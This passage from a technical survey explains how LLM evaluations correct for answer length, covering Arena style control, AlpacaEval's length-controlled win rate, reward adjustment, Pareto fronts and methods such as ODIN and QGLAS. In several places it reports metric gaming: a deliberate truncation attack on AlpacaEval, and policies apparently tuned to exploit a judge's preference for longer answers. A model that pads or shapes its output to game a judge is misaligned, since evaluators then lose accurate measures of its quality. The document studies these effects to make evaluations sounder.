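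Slopes can also differ between tasks. According to the *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), response style affected votes differently in web search than in ordinary chat, so in August 2025 the operators made the unadjusted ranking the default for search while they studied the difference. Arena publishes rankings both with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, but not for web development, images or video.

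The list of features has grown since 2024. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* introduced a version that also adjusts for the number of emojis and for five levels of sentiment. In May 2026, Arena added two features to the main regression for votes that it collects by turning some one-model chats into comparisons. They correct for a preference for the answer on the left and for the advantage a model gets when its developer also made the model that wrote the earlier turns of the chat.

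These two corrections are easier to trust than the one for length. Arena picks both models at random for these comparisons, so the side of the screen and the earlier conversation should have little to do with which model is better. But the length of a model's answer is part of what the visitor is judging.

Anyone who disagrees with Arena's choices can test others, at least on the votes it has released. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, includes the extension for style features. A reader could use it to check whether a model's rank depends on whether length is measured as a relative difference or a log ratio.

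### Adjusting reward scores

The same idea works for scores from a reward model. An evaluator can regress the reward on the length of the answer, take the fitted slope $b$, and move every answer to a common length $L_0$:

$$R_{\text{adj}}(x,y) = R(x,y) - b\,\big(L(y)-L_0\big)$$

Unlike the bucket method, regression doesn't need answers of the same length from both policies, but it assumes that a straight line describes the relationship between reward and length at every length. If the reward levels off at some length, as Zhao and colleagues found, a straight line will overcorrect the longest answers.

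*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) reports length-controlled rewards beside the original ones. It compares its training method, QRPO, with three others: DPO, SimPO and REBEL. The table gives average rewards for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Magpie-Air, a set of chat prompts and answers.

| Method | Original reward | Length-controlled reward |
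|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.1519 | 0.1518 |
| DPO | 0.1943 | 0.1904 |
| REBEL | 0.1937 | 0.1889 |
| SimPO | 0.1976 | 0.1975 |
| QRPO | 0.1972 | 0.2005 |

SimPO is slightly ahead on the original reward and QRPO on the length-controlled one. The choice between the two columns has a limited effect, though, since DPO keeps 91% of its gain after the adjustment and REBEL keeps 89%. One reason is probably that the developers of the reward model, ArmoRM, trained it to counteract length bias, so a length adjustment removes less from its scores than from those of an ordinary reward model.

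Adjusting for length can add noise, as with the win rates of Lee and colleagues. Matrenok and colleagues trained each model with three random seeds. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, SimPO's standard deviation across seeds was 0.0002 for the original reward and 0.0009 for the length-controlled one. QRPO's lead over SimPO on that dataset after length control, 0.1556 to 0.1535, is within the noise.

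They also measured how strongly each trained policy favors length. For each answer, they took the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, multiplied the logarithm of that ratio by $\beta$, and fitted a line relating the result to how long the answer was for its prompt. DPO raised the probability of longer answers more than that of shorter ones. SimPO wrote shorter answers on average than DPO, but its slope was about the same, so a drop in average length doesn't show that a policy has stopped favoring length. QRPO and REBEL, which learn directly from reward scores instead of preference pairs, favored length much less.

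A length adjustment depends on the judge as well as on the policy. For the Llama model trained with QRPO on UltraFeedback, length control raised the ArmoRM reward from 0.1504 to 0.1556. On AlpacaEval, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, length control lowered the same model's win rate from 65.6% to 49.8%. An evaluator therefore can't estimate a length slope with one judge and use it to correct another's judgments.

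## AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

The QRPO model's fall from 65.6% to 49.8% comes from AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, probably the best-known length adjustment for automatic judges. It fits a logistic regression to the verdicts and sets the length difference to zero, as Chatbot Arena's style control does, but it also gives each policy its own length coefficient and adds a term for prompt difficulty.

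### The benchmark in 2024

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early open chat model. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and judged them against the tested model's answers. The software randomized the order of the two answers in each pair. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a run cost less than $10 and took under three minutes, so developers could do one after every training experiment.

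AlpacaEval's developers didn't correct for length at first because people preferred longer answers about as much as the automatic judges did. When two answers differed by more than 30 characters, the human annotators chose the longer one 64% of the time, and the recommended GPT-4 judges did so 65% to 68% of the time. A rule that always picked the longer answer agreed with the majority of annotators 62.2% of the time, almost as often as a single annotator did (65.7%).

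This similarity offered little protection once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, because developers could now tune their models to win. Hu and colleagues raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70.2% just by prompting it for detailed, relevant and logical answers. The same prompt raised GPT-3.5's win rate from 15.5% to 29.9%. Some of these gains may reflect better answers, but the models themselves hadn't changed. In March 2024, the maintainers made the length-controlled win rate the default score.

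### The three terms of the regression

Let $m$ be the tested policy and $b$ the baseline. Dubois and colleagues model the log-odds of $m$ winning on prompt $x$ as

$$\log\frac{P(m \text{ wins})}{P(b \text{ wins})} = (\theta_m-\theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{L_m-L_b}{\sigma_m}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x$$

The policy term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the difference in general strength.

In the length term, $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of the length difference across prompts, and $\phi_m$ is the effect of length for this policy. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96 and three give 0.995, so increasing the difference beyond two standard deviations has hardly any further effect.

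In the instruction term, $d_x$ describes how difficult the prompt is for the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ describes how strongly the tested policy's results depend on that difficulty. If GPT-4 Turbo is weak on a prompt, most policies have a better chance of beating it there.

The length-controlled win rate leaves out the length term and averages the predicted chance of winning over all prompts:

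$$100\cdot E\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-\theta_b)-(\psi_m-\psi_b)d_x}}\right]$$

Suppose the policy term is −0.2, the length coefficient is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. On a prompt where the policy's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 times 0.76, or 0.61. The log-odds are then 0.41, which gives the policy a 60% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.2 and the chance is 45%, so the regression predicts that the policy would lose most of these comparisons at equal length.

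This form keeps two properties of an ordinary win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, because all three terms are zero. Two policies' win rates against each other add up to 100%, because swapping the policies reverses the sign of every term, since $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$. The plain length ratio that Lee and colleagues used doesn't have this symmetry.

Because the strengths are on one scale, the fitted model can also predict results between two policies that no judge has compared. Claude 3 Opus has a length-controlled win rate of 40.4% (log-odds of about −0.39), and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 has 30.2% (about −0.84). If we ignore the instruction term, the difference of 0.45 means that Claude 3 Opus should win about 61% of direct comparisons at equal length. This assumes that a model's strength against GPT-4 Turbo carries over to other opponents.

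### Fitting the coefficients

Dubois and colleagues first estimate each prompt's difficulty by fitting one regression to the verdicts on all the leaderboard's models, with $\psi_m-\psi_b$ fixed at 1. They keep only the 805 difficulty values from this fit. Then they fit each model's other three numbers separately, using that model's own 805 verdicts. They penalize large coefficients to avoid fitting noise, and use five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the regression on four fifths of the data and checks it on the rest.

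Fitting each model separately keeps a new leaderboard entry from changing older scores. The drawback is that the difficulty values come from the models that were on the leaderboard in early 2024. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that refitting these values would give better estimates, but they don't think the improvement justifies constantly changing the leaderboard.

Length-Controlled AlpacaEval includes the instruction term mainly to make the estimates more precise. The term can also reduce the bias that arises when the type of prompt affects both length and verdict. In the earlier example, if how-to questions are hard for the baseline and most models do well on them, the difficulty values account for this instead of the length coefficient. But all models share the same difficulty value for each prompt. If one policy has become unusually good at how-to questions and also writes more on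 them, its length coefficient will probably include some of that skill.

### Asking for concise or detailed answers

Dubois and colleagues tried their requests for concise and detailed answers on several models, including the baseline, and also calculated the length-controlled win rates.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Ordinary: raw | Ordinary: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
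|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |

Asking the baseline for detail raises its win rate by 14.3 points without length control, but by only 1.6 points with it. Asking for concise answers lowers the win rate by 27.1 points without length control and 8.1 points with it. Some of the remaining 8.1-point loss may be fair, if the concise answers left out things that users needed.

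Dubois and colleagues summarize the test by dividing the standard deviation of a model's three scores by their mean. Length control lowers this figure from about 25% to 10%. (AlpacaEval's documentation gives 21% and 6%.) Part of the drop occurs because length control roughly doubles the weaker models' mean scores, and dividing by a larger mean gives a smaller figure. The range of scores for the June 2023 GPT-4 shrinks only from 13.8 to 12.2 percentage points, and the range for GPT-3.5 Turbo grows from 5.4 to 6.2.

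Log-odds give a fairer comparison, since a gain of five points means more at 10% than at 50%. On that scale, the range shrinks by about 40% for the June 2023 GPT-4 and by a third for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is a real improvement, but the prompt can still change which model scores higher. The June 2023 GPT-4 scores well above Mixtral when both get an ordinary prompt, but below it when only GPT-4 is asked to be concise.

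### Cutting the bad answers short

Dubois and colleagues also tried to cheat their own metric. They took GPT-4's answers, kept the ones that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9% when they fitted the regression without a penalty on the length coefficient.

The trick works because the answers that lose are now all very short. The regression attributes the losses to the answers' length and predicts that the policy would win far more often if it wrote as much as the baseline. To counter this, Dubois and colleagues add a weak penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, so the regression attributes poor results to the policy term first. This lowers the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. They found that the penalty made no noticeable difference to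 ordinary models.

This attack wouldn't have helped, since the older GPT-4 versions on the leaderboard scored between 30% and 38% with their ordinary answers. I'm more concerned about a policy that wasn't designed to exploit the metric but behaves a little like the truncated one. It might refuse or give up in a sentence on the prompts it can't handle, and answer the others in full. Length control would then credit it with long answers that it may not be able to write.

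### Two simpler corrections

AlpacaEval users had already proposed other ways to correct for length. The length-balanced win rate splits the prompts into those where the policy wrote more than the baseline and those where it wrote less, calculates a win rate for each group, and averages the two. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions and kept the best, a scaled logistic curve.

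| Metric | Points gained by truncating | Variation across prompts | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

The length-balanced rate gives both groups equal weight, regardless of how many prompts each contains. Suppose a policy writes more than the baseline on 765 prompts and wins 60% of them, and writes less on 40 prompts and wins 12 of them. Its raw win rate is 58.5%, but its length-balanced rate is the average of 60% and 30%, or 45%. Three more wins among the 40 prompts would raise the length-balanced rate to almost 49%.

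The same weighting explains why truncation raises the score so much. The truncated answers are all in the shorter group, where the policy loses nearly every comparison. The longer group contains only the few good answers that are longer than the baseline's. If the policy wins about 90% of those, its length-balanced score is about 45%, although it loses almost every comparison overall.

The length-normalized rate does surprisingly well for such a simple method, and truncation raises it less than it raises the length-controlled rate. It also has no per-policy length coefficient for a developer to manipulate. But it assumes that a given average length difference has the same effect on every policy's win rate, and it isn't a true win rate, because two policies' scores need not add up to 100%. Dubois and colleagues chose the length-controlled rate because it is easier to interpret and scored better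 on the other two tests.

### What agreement with Chatbot Arena can prove

The main evidence for length control is that it brings AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, which comes from human votes. Dubois and colleagues measured this with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Length control raised it from 0.94 to 0.98. Over 38 models, this means that a model's two ranks typically differ by about two places instead of about four.

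This is a useful improvement, but the evidence for it isn't strong. Dubois and colleagues ran a bootstrap test, which recalculates the correlations on many random resamples, and got a p-value of 0.07, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. They also compared several corrections on the same Arena rankings, and the best of several methods tends to look slightly better than it is.

Many of the changes in rank follow a pattern. Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, mostly rose, and open models trained on preferences fell the most:

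| Model | Average characters | Raw | Length-controlled | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
| Snorkel's Mistral, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Contextual's KTO-trained Mistral | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |

Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length. That seems likely, since the developers of those models could run AlpacaEval after every experiment and keep the version that scored best.

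Arena's voters also favor longer answers, as the coefficients from its style control show. If GPT-4 Turbo and the voters had favored length equally, removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval alone should have made the two rankings less similar. They became more similar, so GPT-4 Turbo probably gave length more weight than the voters did, which is a good reason to correct for some of the effect of length.

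Agreement with Arena isn't evidence that removing all of the effect of length is right. The correction that best predicts Arena's votes would presumably keep as much of that effect as the voters showed, whether or not they had good reasons for it. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its users may focus on surface features. Arena's style-controlled ranking, which LMSYS introduced later in 2024, would be a better test of an equal-length metric.

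The correlation, which comes from ranking 38 very different models, also doesn't show whether the metric can tell two similar models apart. Most developers want to compare similar models, such as a policy before and after preference training. The AlpacaEval leaderboard ranges from models that win 2% of comparisons to models that win half, and any reasonable metric will put most of them in the right order.

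### When a policy nearly always writes more

If a policy nearly always writes longer outputs than the baseline, few or no verdicts are on pairs of similar length, so the length-controlled win rate is an extrapolation. The tanh function applied to the length difference makes this worse, because it is almost flat where the data are.

Suppose a policy's answers are on average 600 characters longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 200, and it wins 60% of comparisons. Most of its answers are 400 to 800 characters longer, or two to four standard deviations. Over that range, tanh rises only from 0.96 to 0.999. Two very different explanations then fit the verdicts almost equally well:

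| | Length doesn't matter | Length matters |
|---|---|---|
| Policy term | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Length coefficient | 0 | 0.8 |
| Predicted win rate at 400 extra characters | 59.9% | 59.2% |
| Predicted win rate at 800 extra characters | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 60% | 40% |

The explanations differ by at most 0.7 points over the usual range of lengths, and the standard error of a win rate on 805 prompts is about 1.7 points, so the verdicts can't show which one is right. The result instead depends on the penalty on the length coefficient, which favors a small coefficient and so gives a score near 60%. A policy that lengthens every answer by a similar amount could therefore keep most of its advantage from length, while one that lengthens some answers much more than others would lose it.

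That evidently didn't happen when GPT-4 Turbo gave detailed answers, since length control removed most of its gain. The extra length probably varied enough between prompts for the regression to detect its effect.

The same difficulty affects policies that write much less than the baseline. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked to be concise, its answers were presumably shorter than its ordinary ones on nearly every prompt. The regression predicted a win rate of 41.9% for the concise version at the baseline's lengths. GPT-4 Turbo without that request is the baseline, so it scores 50% by construction. The prediction was therefore about 8 points too low, unless the request also made the answers worse in ways unrelated to length.

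The prediction for Mixtral was closer to the win rate the model achieved when it wrote longer answers. With an ordinary prompt, Mixtral won 18.3% of comparisons, and the regression predicted 23.7% at equal length. When asked for detail, it won 24.6%. Length control changed that figure by little more than a point, which suggests that the detailed answers were about as long as the baseline's on average.

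Average lengths alone don't show how far a prediction extrapolates from the observed answers. An evaluator should also report the number of prompts on which the policy wrote less than the baseline, and the number on which its answer was within, say, 10% of the baseline's length. If these numbers are small, it is safer to ask the policy for answers of the baseline's length and judge those.

### How papers have used it since

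The length-controlled win rate soon became a headline result in papers on preference training. *RainbowPO*, by Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), combined features of several DPO variants and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 51.7%, which they describe as surpassing GPT-4 Turbo. Its raw win rate was 47.9%, so the claim depends on the length adjustment.

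The adjustment also changed the ranking of the methods. After one pass through the training data, a variant called CPO had a raw win rate of 34.9%, and another called KTO had 33.2%. With length control, CPO fell to 31.9% and KTO rose to 35.6%. CPO's answers were longer, averaging 2,155 characters to KTO's 1,876.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.8 points for the length-controlled win rate and 1.5 for the raw one. The controlled rate looks more precise, probably because it averages fitted probabilities, which vary less from prompt to prompt than the actual verdicts do. If so, its standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the length coefficient. That uncertainty can be large when a policy rarely writes as much as the baseline.

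The win rate also depends on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the RainbowPO model's length-controlled win rate was 63.9%, 12 points higher than with GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues found that three judges ranked five models in the same order, but Mistral Large scored 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% when it judged its own answers.

Many later papers, such as *SP^2DPO* (2026), report both the raw and controlled rates, and some draw conclusions from the gap between them. *AdaDPO* (2026) compares a new training method with DPO at 16 combinations of settings. The new method had the higher length-controlled rate in 13 combinations but the higher raw rate in only 9. In 14, its controlled rate exceeded its raw rate by more than DPO's did, which the paper interprets as less exploitation of length.

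This interpretation is plausible but imprecise. If the judge favors longer answers, any policy that produces shorter answers than GPT-4 Turbo gets a length-controlled win rate above its raw win rate, and shortening its answers further usually widens the gap. The gap therefore depends partly on the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and also on the length coefficient. The new method produced shorter answers than DPO on average in only 12 of the 16 combinations, so in at least two combinations its gap was larger even though its answers were not shorter.

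Raw and length-controlled win rates can differ greatly. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) reports that most of the training methods it tested raised the raw win rate, while many lowered the length-controlled one. Its best method scored about 36% raw and 17% after length control. The baseline was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that AlpacaEval used before GPT-4 Turbo. Such a large correction suggests that the trained model usually wrote far more than the baseline, which is when the prediction at equal length is least reliable.

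The regression behind the length-controlled win rate removes only the advantage that it attributes to length, rather than subtracting a fixed amount per character. A policy whose longer answers win no more often than its shorter ones should therefore lose little. Authors sometimes describe length control as a penalty on long answers instead. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) attributes one policy's low score to the length correction because its answers were about 200 characters longer than those of the policy it was compared with. Comparing the two policies' raw win rates would show whether the correction was responsible.

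Other researchers have applied the regression to different tasks. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* uses it to judge how well answers suit a particular user. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) uses it for translations. There, the length-controlled and raw win rates agree within 1 to 2 points, which makes sense because the source text largely determines how long a translation should be. The translation paper also recommends about 400 items per comparison and reports only raw win rates for smaller sets.

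AlpacaEval's public leaderboard no longer seems to be updated. The last official snapshot dates from December 27, 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page by the software vendor Klu. The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, is also out of date. An 8-billion-parameter model could match its answers in 2024, so current frontier models would presumably win nearly every comparison, and their scores would be too close to rank them.

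No single test has replaced AlpacaEval, and it is still in use. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) uses it alongside MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, because all three are common in work on post-training. Ayyagari replaced the GPT-4 Turbo judge with newer Gemini and Claude models and reported raw win rates, because he was studying how often a judge changes its verdict when given the same pair of responses again. Length control can't make those verdicts more consistent, because it adjusts only the overall score.

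For Ayyagari's main judge, four to six of every nine neighboring pairs on the leaderboards were too close to separate statistically, mostly because the benchmarks have a limited number of prompts. A lead of a point or two in length-controlled win rate probably deserves caution too. Ayyagari also checked 15 expected results between pairs of models. Length appeared to distort one of them. In another, the judges disagreed, and one of two length adjustments removed the disagreement while the other did not.

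Some researchers now use newer tests instead. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, which studies how to limit length during training, uses a newer version of Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge, along with IFBench, a test of instruction following. It reports quality and average token count separately. For current commercial models, people can consult Arena's style-controlled rankings, which use new votes and have no fixed baseline that could become outdated.

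## Plotting quality against length

An evaluator who reports quality and length separately doesn't need a formula for the effect of length. Each policy is a point on a plot, with average output length on one axis and quality on the other. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) instead plotted how each policy's quality varied across its shorter and longer summaries.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well without being longer, and is strictly ahead on score or length. If $\bar S_p$ is policy $p$'s average score and $\bar L_p$ its average length, then $q$ dominates $p$ when

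$$\bar S_q \ge \bar S_p \quad\text{and}\quad \bar L_q \le \bar L_p$$

and at least one of the two inequalities is strict. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

Suppose three policies score 60 at 150 tokens, 58 at 180 tokens and 66 at 240 tokens. The 150-token policy dominates the 180-token one, whose outputs are longer and score lower. The 150-token and 240-token policies don't dominate each other, so both are on the front.

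Comparing two training methods takes several policies from each. Developers can get them by retraining with a different KL coefficient, or with a penalty that subtracts some reward for every token. They can also save checkpoints during training, since early checkpoints have usually lengthened less. For a finished policy, an evaluator can vary the token budget, using any of the ways of imposing a length. The front of method $M$ at length $\ell$ is then the best score among its policies that average no more than $\ell$ tokens:

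$$F_M(\ell)=\max\{\bar S_p : p\in M,\ \bar L_p\le \ell\}$$

The evaluator compares the two fronts at every length that both methods reach. If one method's policies average 150 to 220 tokens and the other's 260 to 400, the plot can't show which is better at equal length.

When each point comes from a separate training run, a gap between the fronts at 200 tokens means one method can produce a better 200-token policy. A developer can't infer from the gap what an existing 300-token policy would score if it had to write 200 tokens.

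### When two fronts cross

These are invented scores for the best policies from two methods:

| Average tokens | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 54 |
| 200 | 66 | 65 |
| 300 | 68 | 73 |

A developer with room for 200 tokens should choose method A, and one with room for 300 should choose method B. The average score depends on which lengths the evaluator happened to plot. Over all three lengths, A leads 64.7 to 64.0, but without the 100-token row, B leads 69 to 67.

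To rank the methods with a single number, the evaluator has to put a price on length. If 100 extra tokens cost as much as $v$ points of quality, a policy is worth

$$\bar S_p - v\,\frac{\bar L_p}{100}$$

When $v$ is 2, A's best policy is worth 62 and B's is worth 67. When $v$ is 8, A's is worth 52 and B's is worth 49. The ranking changes when $v$ is 6.5 points per 100 tokens, and a developer can't determine from the table whether users' time is worth more or less than that.

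A penalty per token can also favor a different policy than a hard limit does. A's 200-token policy is the best choice under a 200-token limit, but it is not the best of the six at any per-token penalty $v$. It beats A's 100-token policy only if $v$ is below 6, and B's 300-token policy only if $v$ is above 7.

### ODIN's two reward scores

In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues used Pareto fronts to test a new kind of reward model. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score. ODIN gives two, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$, and learns to predict people's choices from their sum. During training, it also minimises

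$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. This is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. Another term pushes the two scores to rely on different features of the answer. Developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score alone.

Chen and colleagues trained the reward models on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. The rank correlation between score and length was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for ODIN's quality score. ODIN was only slightly less accurate at predicting people's choices, at 69.2% compared with 70.1% for the ordinary model.

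ODIN still tended to score the longer answer in a pair higher. It agreed with people's preferences in 82.4% of pairs where they preferred the longer answer and 45.4% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, which implies that ODIN scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of all test pairs. The same calculation gives 78% for the ordinary reward model. The correlation between score and length across all prompts can be close to zero even if longer answers score higher on each prompt, for example if prompts that call for long answers get low scores overall.

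### The fronts and the human comparison

Chen and colleagues started with Vicuna-7B, a chat model, and trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. They varied the learning rate, the KL coefficient and several other settings, and evaluated three checkpoints from each run. Because most of the first ReMax policies averaged more than 225 tokens, the researchers added intermediate KL coefficients to cover other output lengths. They also trained Vicuna with DPO for comparison.

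GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 300 open-ended prompts with Vicuna's, seeing each pair in both orders. The results went into a win score:

$$50 + 100\times\frac{n_{\text{win}}-n_{\text{lose}}}{n}$$

A win score differs from a win rate. A policy that wins 50% of comparisons, loses 30% and ties 20% has a win score of 70, but a win rate of 60% if ties count as half.

With either algorithm, the ODIN front was above the ordinary one at every average length from 210 tokens upward. Chen and colleagues disregarded policies with shorter answers because answers much shorter than Vicuna's, which averaged 220 tokens, may be of lower quality.

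With the ordinary reward model, a stronger KL penalty limited the growth in length but also lowered the win score, moving results along the front without raising it. Restricting PPO to smaller policy changes at each step raised the front by about 2.5 points. A length penalty also raised it, but by less than ODIN did.

Eight college students then compared ODIN policies with policies trained on the ordinary reward plus a length penalty. Chen and colleagues chose policies of similar average length from each front, at about 220, 238 and 265 tokens. Each comparison used 60 prompts, with at least three ratings per pair of answers. The students preferred the ODIN policies at all three lengths, by a wider margin at the longer ones.

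The instructions asked the students to value brevity, and the policies matched only in average length, so an ODIN policy could gain an advantage by being brief on prompts that suited short answers. In one published example, the prompt asked for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9. An ODIN policy corrected the sum in 18 tokens, while a policy trained with the length penalty used 69 tokens and included a statement that it was glad to have helped.

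Benchmarks with fixed answers show smaller differences. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the ODIN policies scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the ordinary ones at matched lengths of 230, 245 and 260 tokens. At 260 tokens, the ordinary policy scored slightly higher on two of the other three benchmarks. ODIN probably improved how the policies presented their answers more than what they knew.

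### Later tests of ODIN

Lamparth and colleagues describe two later attempts to reproduce ODIN's advantage, neither of which found that ODIN scored higher than ordinary training. Bu and colleagues (2025) trained policies on WebGPT, and their judge preferred the ODIN policy's answer 28% of the time and the ordinary policy's 31% of the time. But the ODIN policy's answers averaged 206 tokens and the ordinary policy's 261, so on a plot of quality against length, ODIN almost matches the ordinary policy with 21% fewer tokens.

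Kim and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model, OpenLLaMA-3B. Their ODIN policy had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 12.19%, compared with 18.97% for the policy trained on the unmodified reward. The starting model scored 16.97%, so training with ODIN apparently made it worse. Lamparth and colleagues caution that the re-implementation may have failed.

That caution seems right to me, since training against even a weak reward model shouldn't usually leave a policy worse than it started. Kim and colleagues were also testing their own method, which scored 37.18%, and researchers often spend less effort tuning rival methods. Even a sound re-implementation would have given only one point for ODIN, not a front. The result is a reason to independently replicate the whole front, but it isn't much evidence that the original was wrong.

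### Equal averages, unequal answers

Two policies plotted at the same average length can still write different amounts on each prompt. Policy B from the earlier example writes 100 tokens on lookups and 300 on how-to questions, averaging 200 tokens and scoring 0.85. If B had to write 200 tokens on every prompt, and its scores changed linearly between 100 and 300 tokens, it would score 0.85 on lookups and 0.65 on how-to questions, or 0.75 overall. Its average length would be the same, but its score would be 0.10 lower because it could no longer write less on lookups and more on how-to questions.

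Choosing where to write more is a skill, so a developer may want it to count in a model's favor on the plot. But a policy can also learn to pad answers where extra length raises the judge's score and shorten them where it doesn't, which would improve its position on the plot too. A lower average length doesn't rule this out, since Matrenok and colleagues found that SimPO still favored length even though its answers were shorter.

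Correcting a reward for length can similarly reduce its correlation with length across prompts without reducing it among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested a method that estimates the effect of length on reward across all prompts and subtracts it. For five reward models on AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across prompts, but rose from 0.10 to 0.12 among answers to the same prompt. The within-prompt correlation is more useful to someone using these reward models to pick the best of several answers to a prompt.

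An evaluator can report how much the two policies' answers differ in length on each prompt, along with the average lengths. If the differences are large, judging only pairs of similar length will show whether one policy's lead depends on those differences.

### More runs make a better front

A front keeps only each method's best runs, so a method with more runs is more likely to have a high score by luck. With 300 prompts and ties on a fifth of them, a win score has a standard error of about 5 points. Suppose every policy from two methods has a true score of 60 at 220 tokens, with independent measurement errors. The best of 5 policies would score about 66 on average, and the best of 20 about 69. The method with 20 runs would appear 3 points better just because its developers tried more settings.

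The bias probably worked against ODIN, because the ordinary fronts included extra runs with length penalties and limits on the reward. This makes ODIN's win more convincing. The 2.5-point gain from smaller PPO steps is much less certain.

Giving each method the same number of runs, as *AdaDPO* does, removes part of the bias, although a shared range of settings may still suit one method better than the other. The evaluator can also choose the runs on the front using one set of prompts and score them on another, so that luck in the selection doesn't affect the scores. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), which tests another reward model designed to ignore length, shows the front along with a moving average of the results, which is less sensitive to a single lucky run.

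The same method can also produce very different results when its developers test it than when a rival does. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), Li, Lou and colleagues introduced GR3, which divides each answer's reward by a factor that grows with the answer's length. Training Qwen3-8B with GR3 raised its Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8, while its average output grew only from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. Ordinary training increased the output to 2,343 tokens, so by their account GR3 halved the length with no loss of quality.

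### QGLAS and two rival methods

GR3 did much worse as a baseline in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, which introduced the QGLAS method. In all these methods, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

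GR3 changes the rewards before this comparison, so a good but long answer can fall below the average and become less likely. QGLAS first calculates each advantage $A_i$ from quality alone, and then adds a bonus:

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda h_i$$

The factor $h_i$ runs from 0 to 1. It is above zero only if the answer already has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average for answers with a positive advantage. The strength $\lambda$ is larger when the good answers in a group have similar rewards. Length can therefore affect how strongly training encourages a good answer, but can't make training discourage it.

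The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash on 13,000 open-ended prompts, using QGLAS, GR3, NVIDIA's GRLC and no length control. On Qwen3-4B, they tried five or six strengths of each length-control method. They averaged scores on IFBench and on two parts of the newer Arena-Hard, hard prompts and creative writing. The table shows some of the Qwen3-4B results:

| Policy | Average score | Average tokens |
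|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 20.46 | 3,792 |
| No length control | 32.04 | 4,207 |
| QGLAS, weakest | 33.35 | 3,629 |
| QGLAS, main setting | 32.28 | 2,845 |
| QGLAS, strongest | 29.04 | 2,274 |
| GR3, main setting | 29.20 | 2,824 |
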